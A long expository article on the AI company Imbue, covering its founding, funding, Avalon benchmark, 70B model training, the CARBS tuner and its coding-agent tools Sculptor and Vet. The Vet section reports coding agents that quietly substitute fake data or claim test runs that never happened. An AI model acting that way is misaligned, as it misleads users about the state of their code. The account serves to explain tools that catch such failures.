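# Imbue (formerly Generally Intelligent): its reasoning models, coding tools and views on safety and agency

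## What Imbue is and how it came about

Imbue is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes software for building, running and checking AI agents, much of it open source. Kanjun Qiu, its chief executive, and Josh Albrecht, its chief technology officer, founded it in 2021. It introduced itself in October 2022 as a research lab called Generally Intelligent, and changed its name to Imbue in September 2023, when it raised $200 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion. About thirty people work there. On its website, Imbue describes its aim as an "open agent ecosystem", in which people can understand, modify and verify the agents that act for them. Its early research was instead on simulated creatures learning to find food.

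A *model* is a program that gets its behavior from training on data rather than from rules a programmer writes. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called its *parameters*; a 70B model has 70 billion of them. The language models behind chatbots start with *pre-training*, the largest stage, in which the model is trained to predict text from an enormous body of writing and code and learns grammar, facts and some problem-solving ability. *Fine-tuning* then trains the model on a much smaller set of examples of a particular task. An *AI agent* is a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal. A chatbot can answer a question about flights, whereas an agent would look up the flights, compare them, book one and check that the booking went through. A *coding agent* writes, runs and changes software.

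### From recruiting software to a research lab

Qiu and Albrecht met at a conference at UC Berkeley in 2014, according to Konrad and Cai's 2023 Forbes profile of the company. Qiu worked at Dropbox, where she became the first chief of staff to its chief executive, Drew Houston. Albrecht had been chief technology officer at several startups and then joined the data team at Addepar, a wealth management firm. Their first company together, Ember Hardware, worked on a virtual reality headset and failed at an early stage.

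The group house the founders shared probably mattered more than the headset. In *Why AI Agents Don't Work (yet)*, a Latent Space podcast interview from just after the renaming, Qiu described starting the house, The Archive, with Albrecht and a few others in 2015. Several housemates went to OpenAI, and two of them, Tom Brown and Ben Mann, are the first two names on the paper about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Jed McCaleb, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, visited regularly, and he and the founders occasionally talked about starting an AI lab. After Ember they considered it seriously but decided it was too early.

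They built Sourceress instead, a recruiting startup that went through the Y Combinator accelerator in 2017 and then raised $3.5 million. The software found people who might suit a job but were not looking for one, and helped the employer write to them. Language models could not yet write a decent email, so Sourceress employed a team of writers and automated as much of their work as it could. Sales reached the millions before growth slowed. Qiu told Latent Space that this was because recruiting has inherently high churn, since a client who fills a vacancy stops hiring and so stops paying. She compared it to the dating business. If 30% of revenue disappears every year, a company has to replace it before it can grow, and the amount to replace gets bigger as the company does.

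In late 2020 the founders shut Sourceress down, returned about $4 million to investors and offered them the chance to reinvest some of it in their next venture. Qiu had learned at Sourceress that employers wanted some reason to trust that a candidate had been properly vetted. She has traced Imbue's later interest in interfaces, which let a user see and check an agent's work, to that problem.

The pair were drawn to research by self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from raw data without human labels, for instance by predicting a missing piece of text from the rest. By early 2020 the approach was working for images as well as language, and Qiu took this as a sign that machines could learn without a teacher, much as people do. She and Albrecht first looked for a startup idea that would use it, and only later thought of simply running a lab. The oldest post in Imbue's blog index,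 an analysis of a self-supervised method for images, dates from August 2020, so the work somewhat predates the official founding year.

### The 2022 launch and Avalon

*Introducing Generally Intelligent*, Imbue's launch statement of October 2022, presented "a new, independent research company" whose goal was capable agents with human-like intelligence. The founders said their backers understood that there were no medium-term commercial milestones. Those backers had already invested more than $20 million and had pledged over $100 million more through a mix of options and technical milestones, so the larger sum depended on later decisions to invest and on the lab's technical progress. McCaleb was the largest investor, and the other backers included Brown, Houston and Jonas Schneider, who had led robotics at OpenAI.

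The lab believed that AI systems of the time struggled to learn from others, to extrapolate safely and to keep learning from small amounts of data. It defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and its research plan followed fairly directly from that definition. The lab would build many environments, set agents tasks in them, and add harder tasks as the agents improved.

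The company released Avalon, the first public product of this plan, on the day of the launch. Avalon is a simulator for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, gradually shifting toward the actions that bring more numerical reward. Reinforcement learning had already produced systems that beat people at Go and Atari games, but those systems tended to fail when the game changed even slightly. *Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022), a paper for the NeurIPS machine learning conference, offered a way to measure that weakness.

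An Avalon agent lives in a 3D world of islands, fruit trees, cliffs and predators. A program generates the worlds, and an agent never sees the same one twice in training. The agent has an energy level, which rises when it eats and falls when an animal attacks it or it drops too far. Its reward is the change in energy from one moment to the next. All twenty tasks have the same reward, controls and physics, and differ only in the world. In *climb*, the agent can reach the food only by climbing, and in *bridge*, a chasm is in the way. Sixteen of the tasks each require one basic skill like these, and the other four (*navigate*, *find*, *gather* and *survive*) combine several.

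The agent's controls correspond to a virtual reality headset and two hand controllers, so people could play the same game. Thirty-two volunteers recorded about 215 hours of play across 1,000 test worlds, with at least five people attempting each world, an average of less than three minutes per attempt. On the resulting scale, 0 is the performance of an agent acting at random and 1 is the human average.

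Albrecht and colleagues trained three standard algorithms, PPO, DreamerV2 and IMPALA, on the sixteen basic tasks and then tested them on all twenty. Some of the scores are below. A "step" is one moment of simulated experience.

| Task | PPO, 50 million steps | DreamerV2, 50 million steps | IMPALA, 50 million steps | IMPALA, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.708 | 0.664 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
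| Avoid a predator | 0.493 | 0.515 | 0.603 | 0.582 |
| Climb | 0.193 | 0.227 | 0.229 | 0.332 |
| Open a door | 0.055 | 0.126 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Throw | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Survive | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.050 | 0.085 |
| All 16 basic tasks | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.247 | 0.274 |
| All 4 combined tasks | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.042 |
| All 20 tasks | 0.165 | 0.199 | 0.203 | 0.228 |

The best agent scored less than a quarter of the human average, and ten times as much training had raised its score only from 0.203 to 0.228. Even these scores depended on a curriculum, in which the simulator used easy worlds first and made them harder as the agent succeeded. Without one, IMPALA learned essentially nothing, because an agent in a randomly chosen world almost never stumbles on food and so almost never gets a reward to learn from.

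Some results on generalization were more encouraging. Agents that trained on many tasks together partly mastered climbing, descending and avoiding predators, which they could not learn in isolation. Agents trained only on the basic tasks also did as well on the combined tasks as agents trained on everything, but this is weak evidence because scores on the combined tasks were close to zero.

### Why the company moved to language models

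A year later Qiu drew two lessons from Avalon, that a curriculum is necessary and that pure reinforcement learning is "not a good vehicle for planning and reasoning". She told Latent Space that the agents could learn impressive physical feats, such as climbing hand over hand or opening doors with several switches, but performed them inconsistently and could not do anything at a higher level. The published scores support her account, though she may have overstated the agents' skill with doors. Agents reached about a tenth of the human score on that task, and some got through by jumping while holding the latch.

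Still, the benchmark supports a narrower conclusion than hers. Three off-the-shelf algorithms did badly on it at a modest scale, and Albrecht and colleagues noted that they had time for only a few baselines. The experiment could not settle whether a better algorithm or far more training would have produced planning.

Besides the scores, Qiu's case for language rested on what people would want from an agent. She thought fairly general agents could probably be trained end to end at some point, with no readable steps in between, but she didn't think people would want them. If an agent reasons in words, its user can read why it did something odd and step in to change its course, which isn't possible with an agent that turns pixels directly into movements. She credited part of the idea to SayCan, a robotics experiment in which a robot reasoned about its task in natural language.

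The change began before the company was renamed. On an earlier version of its website, Generally Intelligent described agents for "the desktop, browser, or editor" that combined large language models with reinforcement learning, and no longer mentioned the islands and fruit trees.

### The 2023 round and the new name

In September 2023 Imbue announced a $200 million Series B (usually a startup's second large funding round) at a valuation of over $1 billion. The named investors were the Astera Institute, the chipmaker Nvidia, Kyle Vogt, who ran the self-driving car company Cruise, and Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion. Imbue later added $12 million from Amazon's Alexa Fund and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Including the $20 million from its launch, the total is about $232 million.

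The round's lead investor was Astera, McCaleb's nonprofit for science and technology projects, which is an unusual lead investor for an AI company. The founders told Konrad and Cai that they had deliberately held no formal meetings with venture capital firms, partly because a nonprofit could be more patient about when products arrived. McCaleb said he still wanted "venture-style" returns in the long run. A demonstration of how the company might eventually build agents persuaded him to invest, though the founders were not ready to show it in public.

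The main argument for raising so much money was computing power. The company had access to about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the founders claimed was roughly as much computing power as OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. It had about 20 employees, or some $10 million of new money for each, and no agent that the public could try. Several prolific AI investors, speaking anonymously to Konrad and Cai, doubted that the team had the credentials to run a serious research lab. Another, who knew the founders, attributed these doubts to venture capitalists' habit of backing only people with the same few prestigious backgrounds. Neither side had much evidence in 2023, and the valuation was based on what the company might do.

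Imbue said its new name better reflected its focus on "imbuing computers with intelligence and human values". Its goal had partly changed, although the company said it had not. At launch, it had promised research into human-like intelligence. In 2023, it promised "practical AI agents", starting with agents that write code for its own engineers, and said the main thing such agents lacked was reasoning. It had no plans at the time to turn its coding agents into products. It went on to train a 70-billion-parameter language model, which it described in June 2024, and released a coding product, Sculptor, in 2025.

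### Imbue in 2026

The billion-dollar valuation is more than three years old and does not show what the company is worth today, although a 2026 job advertisement, Imbue's *Content & Communications Lead*, still cites "$200M raised at over $1B valuation". No news of a later funding round, a sale or a change of leadership had appeared by early December 2026. Qiu remains chief executive and Albrecht chief technology officer. The company is still active, and on November 18, 2026 it published *Bitter lessons we learned from building an open-source coding agent*, a history of its coding tools.

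The company has again changed how it describes its purpose. In *Empowering humans in the age of AI*, Qiu (2025) wrote that she and her colleagues had first assumed that agents which automate computer tasks would distribute power without further effort, but had come to worry that control would go to whoever builds the agents. This worry led to the present emphasis on tools that users control. In January 2026 Albrecht told the staff, in a talk published in Imbue's newsletter, that the company would reorganize around small teams choosing their own projects. By November Imbue was advertising "honest software in your control" on its homepage, with three products under that heading: Studio, a reworking of the personal computer that still had a waitlist; Bouncer, which filters a user's feed on the social network X; and Cloud in a Bottle, for people who want to host their own software.

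Imbue's staff page in mid-2026 listed thirty people, about ten more than at the time of the 2023 round. They included at least five of Avalon's eleven authors, among them both founders. Nineteen people were listed under engineering and one under policy and safety. In 2022 the company called itself "primarily a research organization", but the 2026 page listed only one person under research, Jamie Simon, although job titles at a company this small may not reflect who does what.

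## Reasoning as the missing ability, and the 70-billion-parameter model

In 2023 Imbue argued that agents mainly lacked reasoning, a term it used broadly to cover handling uncertainty, forming and dropping hypotheses, asking for missing information and changing course when a plan isn't working. Qiu gave Latent Space the example of writing an essay, where the writer finishes a draft, notices a weak part, does more research and perhaps rearranges the outline. An agent booking a flight likewise has to judge how sure it is of its choice and interrupt the user only when a mistake would be serious.

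The internet holds surprisingly little explicit reasoning, Qiu said, so a lab could gain a lot by optimizing for reasoning during pre-training. Imbue believed that models trained without code reasoned poorly, perhaps because code is one of the few places online where people write out their reasoning. A program also either passes its tests or doesn't, so researchers can tell whether a change has improved a model. Agents can act through code too, for instance by writing a database query. Imbue therefore planned to pre-train models of more than 100 billion parameters on data designed to reinforce good reasoning, let them use far more computing power per answer, and try them out on coding.

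Some of this has held up, since OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and the reasoning models that followed it also use extra computation when answering. The case for pre-training is weaker. Even if reasoning is the bottleneck and code is the best place to practice it, a lab could fine-tune somebody else's model for far less money. Imbue seems to have regarded this as an open question. *Training a 70B model from scratch* lists finding out how much pre-training adds, compared with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as one of the purposes of the 2024 model.

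The argument also depends on tests being more objective than they are. In Latent Space's June 2024 interview *State of the Art*, Albrecht described two published examples of an agent supposedly solving coding problems. Both solutions passed the tests but were wrong, and one ignored edge cases that would have mattered in real software.

### Keeping 511 machines running

About a dozen engineers and researchers trained the 70B model in early 2024 on chips the 2023 funding had paid for. Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model* describes the cluster as 4,088 H100 chips in 511 machines, less than half of the roughly 10,000 Imbue had said it could use.

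The chips in such a cluster exchange results at every step of training, and none can go on until all of them have finished, so one slow machine delays the rest and one that hangs stops the run. About 10% of the machines failed to boot at first, because of miswired cables, broken power supplies and similar faults. The top level of the network turned out to be eight separate networks with no route between them. In around a quarter of the machines, someone had to unplug and reconnect fragile internal cables. Some faults produced no error message, including Albrecht's favorite, a chip that made arithmetic errors.

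As a rule of thumb, 3% of the machines in a working cluster like this break every week, which here is about 15. The average is a little misleading because a few bad machines break repeatedly, in different ways, until someone repairs them properly. Imbue built up a set of known reliable machines and kept 10% to 20% more of them than a run needed. After a crash, its software checked every machine and restarted the run from the last saved copy on the healthiest ones.

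The engineers often knew that a group of machines contained a bad one without knowing which it was. If a job on 48 machines kept failing, for example, they could treat the machines as a grid of six rows and eight columns. They would launch a small training run on each row (six runs of eight machines) and then on each column (eight runs of six). If only the third row and the fifth column failed, the bad machine would be the one where they cross. This takes 14 small runs, compared with 48 to test every machine separately, and each run still makes several machines work together, which is when some faults appear. The method works less well with two bad machines in different rows and columns, because two rows and two columns fail, leaving four machines that could be faulty. Imbue found that often only one run failed at each stage.

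Software could cause the same kind of trouble as hardware. Long runs gradually slowed because each process paused at a different time to clear unused memory, and each pause held up every other process. The engineers eliminated the slowdown by making all the machines pause at the same time.

### How CARBS chooses settings

Imbue could not afford to train a 70B model several times over, so it had to get the *hyperparameters* right at the first attempt. These are the settings that people choose before training, such as the number of layers in the network or the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The best values depend on the model's size, so a lab can't just copy them from a small model to a big one. Fetterman, Kitanidis and colleagues (2023), in *Tune As You Scale*, introduced the company's solution, a program called CARBS (Cost-Aware Pareto Region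 Bayesian Search). It works roughly as follows:

1. Train a few small models with different settings. Record the score of each and its cost in training time.
2. Keep every trial that no other trial beats on both score and cost. This set is the *Pareto front*. If one trial scores 60 after an hour, another 70 after four hours and another 68 after five, the trial that scored 68 drops out, because a cheaper one did better.
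3. Make small random changes to the settings on the front, to produce a pool of candidates.
4. Use all the trials so far to predict each candidate's score and cost. CARBS does this with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives a range of likely values and not just a single guess. Another Gaussian process, fitted only to the front, estimates the best score to expect at each cost.
5. Run the candidate with the best prospect of beating the front at its own cost, add the result to the record, and go back to step 2.

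The "prospect" in step 5 is a number that CARBS calculates for each candidate $x$:

$$\alpha(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; y(x) - \max(p(x),\, t)\right)\right] \times P_{\text{near}}(x) \times P_{\text{success}}(x)$$

Here $y(x)$ is the candidate's predicted score and $p(x)$ is the front's score at the candidate's expected cost. The term $t$ is the front's score at a cost drawn at random, which keeps the search from spending all its time on small gains among low-cost runs. $P_{\text{near}}$ shrinks as the candidate's settings get further from the front. $P_{\text{success}}$ is the probability that the run will finish rather than fail, for example by running out of memory. CARBS also repeats some trials on the front, because one lucky result there can misdirect the search.

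When the search ends, the front contains good settings for a range of costs. A line fitted through them (number of layers against cost, for example) predicts good settings for a run much more expensive than any in the search.

To test this, Fetterman and colleagues compared CARBS with Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 study of how a model's size should grow with the amount of text it trains on. After 340 runs tuning 19 settings, the result with CARBS was the same: both should grow with the square root of the computing power. Its largest model had 1.5 billion parameters and DeepMind's had 16 billion, so the agreement covers only the lower part of the range. On ProcGen, a set of 16 game-like tasks for reinforcement learning, nine days of tuning raised a standard algorithm's average score from 0.79 to 0.92 with no increase in training time. On three small problems, CARBS did about as well as four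 existing tuners, with more consistent results. Fetterman and colleagues had not expected it to win there, since they built it for problems too big for the other tuners.

### From small models to the full run

The search also needed a score that was informative for small models. The usual measure, how well a model predicts text, changes with the training text, so it can't be used to compare different mixes of data. Multiple-choice questions didn't work at first either, because small models nearly always answered "A". According to Imbue's *Open-sourcing CARBS*, the team therefore fine-tuned every trial model on multiple-choice questions and then measured how much probability it gave to the right letter.

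The search for the best mix of data took more than 1,400 runs and tuned 21 settings: the weights of 11 datasets, three filters for web text, and seven settings for the model's size and training. Books and Wikipedia were by far the most valuable data, and Wikipedia in other languages helped at least as much as Wikipedia in English. Python code was about as useful as ordinary web text, although questions about Python made up about 40% of the score. Code in other languages did not seem to help much.

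This is the most direct evidence Imbue has published on its 2023 argument that code is especially good for reasoning, and it doesn't support that argument. It doesn't refute it either, because the models were small and had to answer in one step. The same search also favored a text filter that proved useless at a larger scale, so its result on code could be wrong too.

After settling on a data mix, Imbue used more than 400 runs to tune seven settings for scale. The results favored networks that were deeper and narrower than usual and suggested that larger models may need somewhat more text per parameter. Imbue then trained one medium-sized model as a check. The company gave its size as 7 billion parameters, while Albrecht remembered it as about 14 billion. The model performed as predicted from the smaller runs, and the team went ahead.

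The final model had 184 layers and was trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is about 29 tokens per parameter, compared with the Chinchilla study's rule of thumb of roughly 20. Imbue chose both totals to match Meta's Llama 2 70B, so the ratio did not come from the search. Training went smoothly on the first attempt, and the result was close to the forecast. One run can't establish how reliable CARBS is, but it was impressive engineering for a dozen people who couldn't afford a second try.

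### Cleaning the benchmarks

To evaluate its model, Imbue chose 11 public datasets of questions on reading, common sense, science, ethics and arithmetic, and put them all into multiple-choice form. Many of the questions were bad. Imbue's *Sanitized open-source datasets for natural language and code understanding* includes one on which ten human annotators split evenly between the answers "keep your brain clean" and "should be ate when they are green", with an average confidence of 1.7 out of 10.

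Imbue paid annotators to find such questions. For each question, ten people each picked an answer, rated their confidence and rated 13 possible faults, which makes 150 judgments per question. The 450,000 judgments therefore cover 3,000 questions, of which Imbue analyzed only 1,000. Imbue fine-tuned Llama 3 70B, Meta's newer model, to predict whether a question belonged to the better or the worse half. The classifier was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

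That is a weak filter, and Imbue used it to remove only the 4.2% of public questions that the classifier rated lowest, so the "sanitized" datasets are mostly the original ones. Staff also corrected 179 wrong answers in the public answer keys by hand. They looked for these among the questions where most models' answers had been marked wrong, so they would have missed any mistake in the key that most models shared. The corrections probably inflate all the models' scores a little.

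On several benchmarks, every model got almost all of the clear questions right, and scores differed mostly because some models were better at guessing the expected answers to confusing questions. Albrecht told Latent Space that many of these benchmarks were "really saturated" once the ambiguous questions were fixed. Imbue's own headline result relies on these benchmarks, but if they are saturated, they are of little use for judging which model reasons better.

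Imbue also wrote a new test, CodeComprehension. A program generates short pieces of Python code, and the model has to pick the correct output. The wrong options come from plausible mistakes in working through the code. A person with scratch paper should answer nearly every question correctly.

### Did it beat GPT-4o?

In the headline result, Imbue's model outperformed GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, on these benchmarks, but the test conditions differed. Imbue had fine-tuned its model on thousands of questions from the same benchmarks. GPT-4o had no such tuning and was tested without chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

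Imbue's own experiments give an idea of how much the tuning was worth. Imbue fine-tuned a model on different sets of questions and recorded its accuracy on three of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tuned on all benchmarks | Tuned on all except this one | Tuned on very simple dummy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa | 85% | 75% | 68% |
| BoolQ | 88% | 79% | 65% |
| RACE | 85% | 70% | 56% |

Practice on a benchmark's own questions raised scores by 9 to 15 percentage points. GPT-4o could follow instructions but had not had this practice, so its situation was probably closest to the middle column.

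The pattern of wins fits this explanation. Imbue's model had its largest leads over GPT-4o on datasets such as ETHICS, where the right answer depends on a subjective line drawn by the dataset's makers, which a model can learn through fine-tuning. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which like GPT-4o had no such tuning, judged about 65% of the scenarios unethical, compared with 43% in the answer key. GPT-4o did better on ARC, which tests knowledge of science. It did badly on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, because it wasn't allowed to write out its reasoning.

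The clearest example is CodeComprehension, where GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored around 70% to 75%. Imbue's model was close to perfect, but so were Llama 2 and Llama 3 once Imbue had fine-tuned them in the same way, so the higher scores did not come from anything special about Imbue's pre-training.

The two Llama models are therefore the fairer comparison, but Imbue's write-ups differ on how its model compares with them. Imbue wrote in its overview that the model "approaches" Llama 3 70B, and in its evaluation post that it is comparable to both Llamas. In the CARBS post, Imbue rated it roughly similar to Llama 2 on most datasets but worse overall, mainly because of GSM8K and ARC. The different metrics may partly explain this. The evaluation post uses plain accuracy on the 11 cleaned datasets, while the CARBS metric uses 14 datasets and weights some far more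 heavily than others.

On any of these readings, the result is disappointing for the 2023 thesis. Llama 2 was a general-purpose model of the same size, trained on about as much text. Imbue's model was supposed to reason better, but at best it matched Llama 2 on benchmarks Imbue had picked to test reasoning. Imbue also stressed that Llama 3 had trained on more than seven times as much data as its own model. But if Llama 2 was also comparable to Llama 3, the extra data made little difference on these benchmarks, and coming close to Llama 3 on them doesn't prove much.

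Imbue disclosed most of the relevant caveats. It wrote that GPT-4o could have scored higher, but argued that banning chain-of-thought was the most faithful comparison because its own model also answered without it. It did a single pre-training run and a single search for fine-tuning settings, gave the Llamas the same treatment, and tested all the models on questions it had kept out of the tuning. It also argued that one-letter answers show more directly what a model learned in pre-training than longer answers, which depend heavily on later training.

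These are good defenses of the measurement, but they give less support to Imbue's thesis that pre-training for reasoning makes better agents. A model that must answer with one letter cannot ask a question, gather information or change its plan, and those were the abilities Imbue had said agents lacked. The company also did not describe, in any of its 2024 posts, the special reasoning data it had promised the year before. The project was a poor test of the thesis, though it was a good test of whether a small team could train a large model.

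### What Imbue released and what came after

Imbue kept the model's weights (the trained parameters) private, so outsiders can't check its scores. It released nearly everything else: the scripts for checking machines, the cleaned datasets and newly written private versions of them, the human judgments, the question-quality classifier, CodeComprehension and CARBS. Jonathan Frankle, the chief AI scientist at Databricks and the other guest on Latent Space, said this was more useful than another set of weights, because plenty of weights were already available and nobody had published this kind of practical detail.

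The clearest case of outside use is PufferLib, a free library for reinforcement learning. Its developers added CARBS and at first recommended it as far better than standard methods, but later replaced it with their own method, Protein. PufferAI's *PufferLib 3.0* reported that CARBS failed some very simple tests. A lucky run could throw off its estimate of the front, and it could also get stuck when its estimates were good. If CARBS predicts that every candidate will do exactly as well as the front, the expected improvement is zero everywhere and the search becomes random, even when more expensive runs would be worth trying. Protein drops the model of the front but keeps the predictions of score and cost. PufferAI has its own tool to promote, but its criticism is specific, and it openly based Protein on CARBS. It still listed Protein as its tuning method in 2026.

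Imbue has not announced another large model since 2024. Albrecht said in the June interview that most of the company's effort was already going into tools for writing, testing and verifying code. Sculptor, the product that came out of that work, runs on other companies' models. Imbue still does some research on training. In July 2026 it released Catalyst, a tool that automates experiments. Imbue's *Automating AI model research with evolution* (2026) reports that Catalyst improved nanochat, an existing open-source language model project, three times as much as a standard automated research agent did.

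## Making agent-written code checkable: Sculptor and the later tools

A coding agent can write a feature in minutes, and the result usually looks finished. The user then has to find out whether it is sound. In the conference talk *Beyond the Prototype*, Albrecht (2025) asked, "What is wrong with this diff?" A *diff* is the list of lines that a change adds and removes. If an agent reports 59 new lines, the user can read them all or merge them (add them to the main version of the code) without reading them. Albrecht's third option was a second AI system that looks for specific defects, such as a password left in the code.

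Other developers of coding tools face this problem too. *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026), by DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, draws on hundreds of failures in more than 15 applications. Users describe what they want in terms of what they see on the screen, while the agent works on the underlying code. This gap leads to hidden bugs and features that fail silently.

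In 2023 Imbue had built coding agents only for its own engineers. When it released one to the public in 2025, a user of Hacker News, a forum for programmers, asked whether this was a pivot. Albrecht, posting as thejash in *Show HN*, replied that the company had put less effort into training models from scratch because so many good open-source models had appeared. He also quoted the 2023 funding announcement, in which Imbue had hoped "ultimately" to release systems that would let anyone build agents. The new product was consistent with that goal, but it ran on Anthropic's models, whereas the plan in the announcement was based on Imbue's own reasoning models.

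### Sculptor in 2025

The first version of Sculptor, a research preview in April 2025, mainly checked code for problems. Imbue's announcement, *Sculptor* (2025), listed missing tests, memory leaks and race conditions (bugs that depend on which of two processes finishes first) among them. Users could send an agent to fix each problem in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer, and read the diff before accepting it. They could also write their own checks, either as ordinary commands or as instructions to a language model.

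Older projects often have hundreds of known warnings, and an agent told to fix them all would bury the requested change in unrelated cleanup. Sculptor therefore recorded the warnings before the agent started, compared them with the warnings afterward, and required the agent to fix only the new ones.

Albrecht also suggested having agents write tests for code that already works and keeping only the tests that pass. These tests can show when a later change alters the program's behavior, but not whether the original behavior was correct. He defined software quality by the number of defects, but gave no figures for how many Sculptor caught.

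The version of Sculptor that Imbue released in late September 2025 was a desktop app for running several copies of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at once. The checker became a beta feature called Suggestions. According to Imbue's *Changelog*, the company turned it on by default in December.

Each agent worked in its own Docker container, an isolated environment where a program sees only the files and tools put there. Imbue's *Containers* explains that each container held a full copy of the project and its own repository in Git, which tracks versions of code. An agent that deleted everything it could reach would destroy the container but not the user's own files. Several agents could also run tests at the same time without interfering with each other. However, an agent with internet access can still send out any secrets in its container, and the container offers no protection from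 a bad change once the user has merged it.

When an agent works in a container, users can't see its work in their own editor. Imbue added Pairing Mode to solve this. It opened the agent's branch (its separate line of changes) on the user's machine and synced it with the container's copy in both directions. The user could run the program and edit the code, then turn Pairing Mode off to get the original files back.

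### Early users and rivals

One tester, who had worked with some of the team years before, built most of a language-learning app with Sculptor and added features while cooking dinner. He noticed that his time had shifted from writing code to reviewing it. Another commenter on thejash's post liked that Claude could "go rogue" safely.

Others complained that Sculptor supported only Claude, didn't run on Intel Macs and used a lot of memory and processor time when idle. One doubted that switching between agents would save time, and said that running a separate database for every agent would strain a laptop. Albrecht conceded the problem with databases, and a colleague agreed that switching between agents was mentally taxing. Another commenter predicted that Anthropic would build or buy a tool like this and that the rest would fail.

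The testimonials on Imbue's product page, *The missing UI for Claude Code*, are weaker evidence. One is from Jed McCaleb, a major Imbue investor, but the page lists him only as Stellar's chief technology officer.

Similar tools already existed. Terragon also ran its agents in containers, but they delivered finished changes for review. Sculptor let the user edit alongside the agent. When Qiu was asked about Conductor, another desktop app for parallel agents, she said that Sculptor's agents ran in containers and so "won't destroy your machine". She added that Imbue was focusing on ways to verify agents' code.

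### One task in the 2026 version

Sculptor has since given up the advantage of containers. The current version, which is free and released under the permissive MIT license, gives each agent a Git *worktree*, an extra folder attached to an existing repository with a different branch open in it. Imbue had previously advertised containers as a way to avoid "the hassle of git worktrees". Container problems may explain the change, since many of the fixes listed in the changelog between October 2025 and January 2026 dealt with Docker failing to start, leftover containers and oversized snapshots.

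*Sculptor*, Imbue's introduction to the repository, describes the steps of a task. Suppose an online shop has a bug that puts items back in the cart after a customer removes them.

1. The user connects the shop's repository and creates a workspace, which gives the agent its own folder and branch.
2. The user types a command for fixing bugs and describes the problem. The agent asks questions until it can reproduce the bug.
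3. The agent writes a test that removes an item and checks that it stays removed. The test fails, which confirms that it detects the bug.
4. The agent changes the code until the test passes.
5. The user reads the diff, runs the shop and asks for corrections.
6. The user merges the branch. If another agent has changed the same lines in the meantime, Git reports a conflict and someone has to choose between the versions.

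Writing the failing test first is better than accepting an agent's claim that it fixed a bug. But the same agent writes both the test and the fix, so a misunderstanding in step 2 can end up in both.

Two agents in separate worktrees can edit the same file without overwriting each other's work. But a worktree is an ordinary folder and doesn't act as a security barrier. Unless something else restricts the agent, it runs with the user's permissions and can read private keys or delete files elsewhere on the computer. Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* likewise describes a worktree as a way to give a task its own branch and directory, with the edits still made on the user's machine. For stronger separation, Docker offers a mode in which the agent works on a private copy inside a virtual machine.

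Imbue's current product page, *Sculptor*, describes agents as "isolated by default", but the isolation it lists is only a worktree, a branch, a terminal and a diff view, with no container or sandbox. The main remaining protection is probably Claude Code's permission requests, which the containers were supposed to make unnecessary. The page's promise that data never leaves the user's machine is also too strong, because an agent that runs on Claude has to send code to Anthropic.

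Imbue now contrasts Sculptor with Conductor on other grounds, citing Sculptor's open-source license, its ready-made commands and a feature that sends agents to fix failed automated tests. A comparison page from Superset (2026), a rival, recommends Sculptor to people who mainly use Claude Code, and its own product to those who run many kinds of agent or work across local and cloud machines. Superset's paid tier costs $20 per user per month.

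### Burnout and reorganization

In a talk Imbue published, Albrecht announced the January 2026 reorganization and described the months around Sculptor's launch. In early 2025 new models and products seemed to arrive every day, and he and Qiu worried that the company would never ship anything people used. They went into "fight mode", working late nights and adding many features, along with bugs. After the launch, the team faced customer reports, performance problems and a backlog of features that competitors already had. It held "stability" weeks but kept adding features during them.

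The product improved, but the staff got "a bit burned out". Over the winter holiday the founders separately concluded that Imbue had adopted standard startup habits, such as feature roadmaps and performance metrics, and forgotten its purpose. Under the new plan, employees would propose open projects and make every decision about the ones they led. Albrecht argued that the plan suited a company whose mission was to give people more control over their lives, and that AI tools had made small projects much faster to ship.

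This is one founder's explanation to his own staff, whom he was trying to persuade. He said Sculptor had daily users and ranked it among the top 5% of startup outcomes, but gave no supporting numbers. Imbue has not published user numbers or revenue for Sculptor or the tools that followed.

The new arrangement did produce a lot of software quickly. Product Hunt's *Imbue*, a page on a site where companies announce products, records seven tools in under eight weeks:

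| Tool | What it does | Launch in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vet | Reviews an agent's work for mistakes | March 6 |
| Offload | Speeds up the tests an agent has to run | March 19 |
| Keystone | Works out how to set up and run a project | March 25 |
| Latchkey | Manages agents' access to online accounts | March 30 |
| mngr | Runs many agents in parallel | April 2 |
| Bouncer | Filters a user's feed on X | April 9 |
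| Blueprint | Plans a coding task before the agent starts | April 28 |

Most of these tools take over one part of the job Sculptor was meant to do. Blueprint, for example, deals with mistakes made before any code exists. According to Clauday's *Imbue Blueprint*, the tool reads the project, asks the questions an experienced engineer would ask, such as whether the change must work with the old version, and gives the resulting plan to the user's preferred agent.

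### Vet, and what happens after a review

Vet began as part of Sculptor and is the most direct descendant of the 2025 checker. *Vet* (Laack, 2026), written by the tool's creator, describes an agent that can't get a feature to work and quietly substitutes fake data, and another that reports passing tests it never ran. The second failure doesn't show in the diff, so Vet can read the agent's conversation with the user as well as the code. According to the repository's documentation, Imbue's *Vet*, the tool takes a snapshot of the project and the change, adds the user's goal and the conversation if it has them, uses a language model to check for problems, and removes weak or duplicate findings. Users can rewrite its 34 built-in guides to different kinds of mistakes.

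Laack credits Vet with "high precision" but gives no measurements. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) comes closest to testing this, using tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems. One agent wrote a solution, either Vet or Anthropic's Claude Code Review examined it, and another agent acted on the review. The average score did not change by a statistically significant amount, and in more than 70% of trials the score did not change at all.

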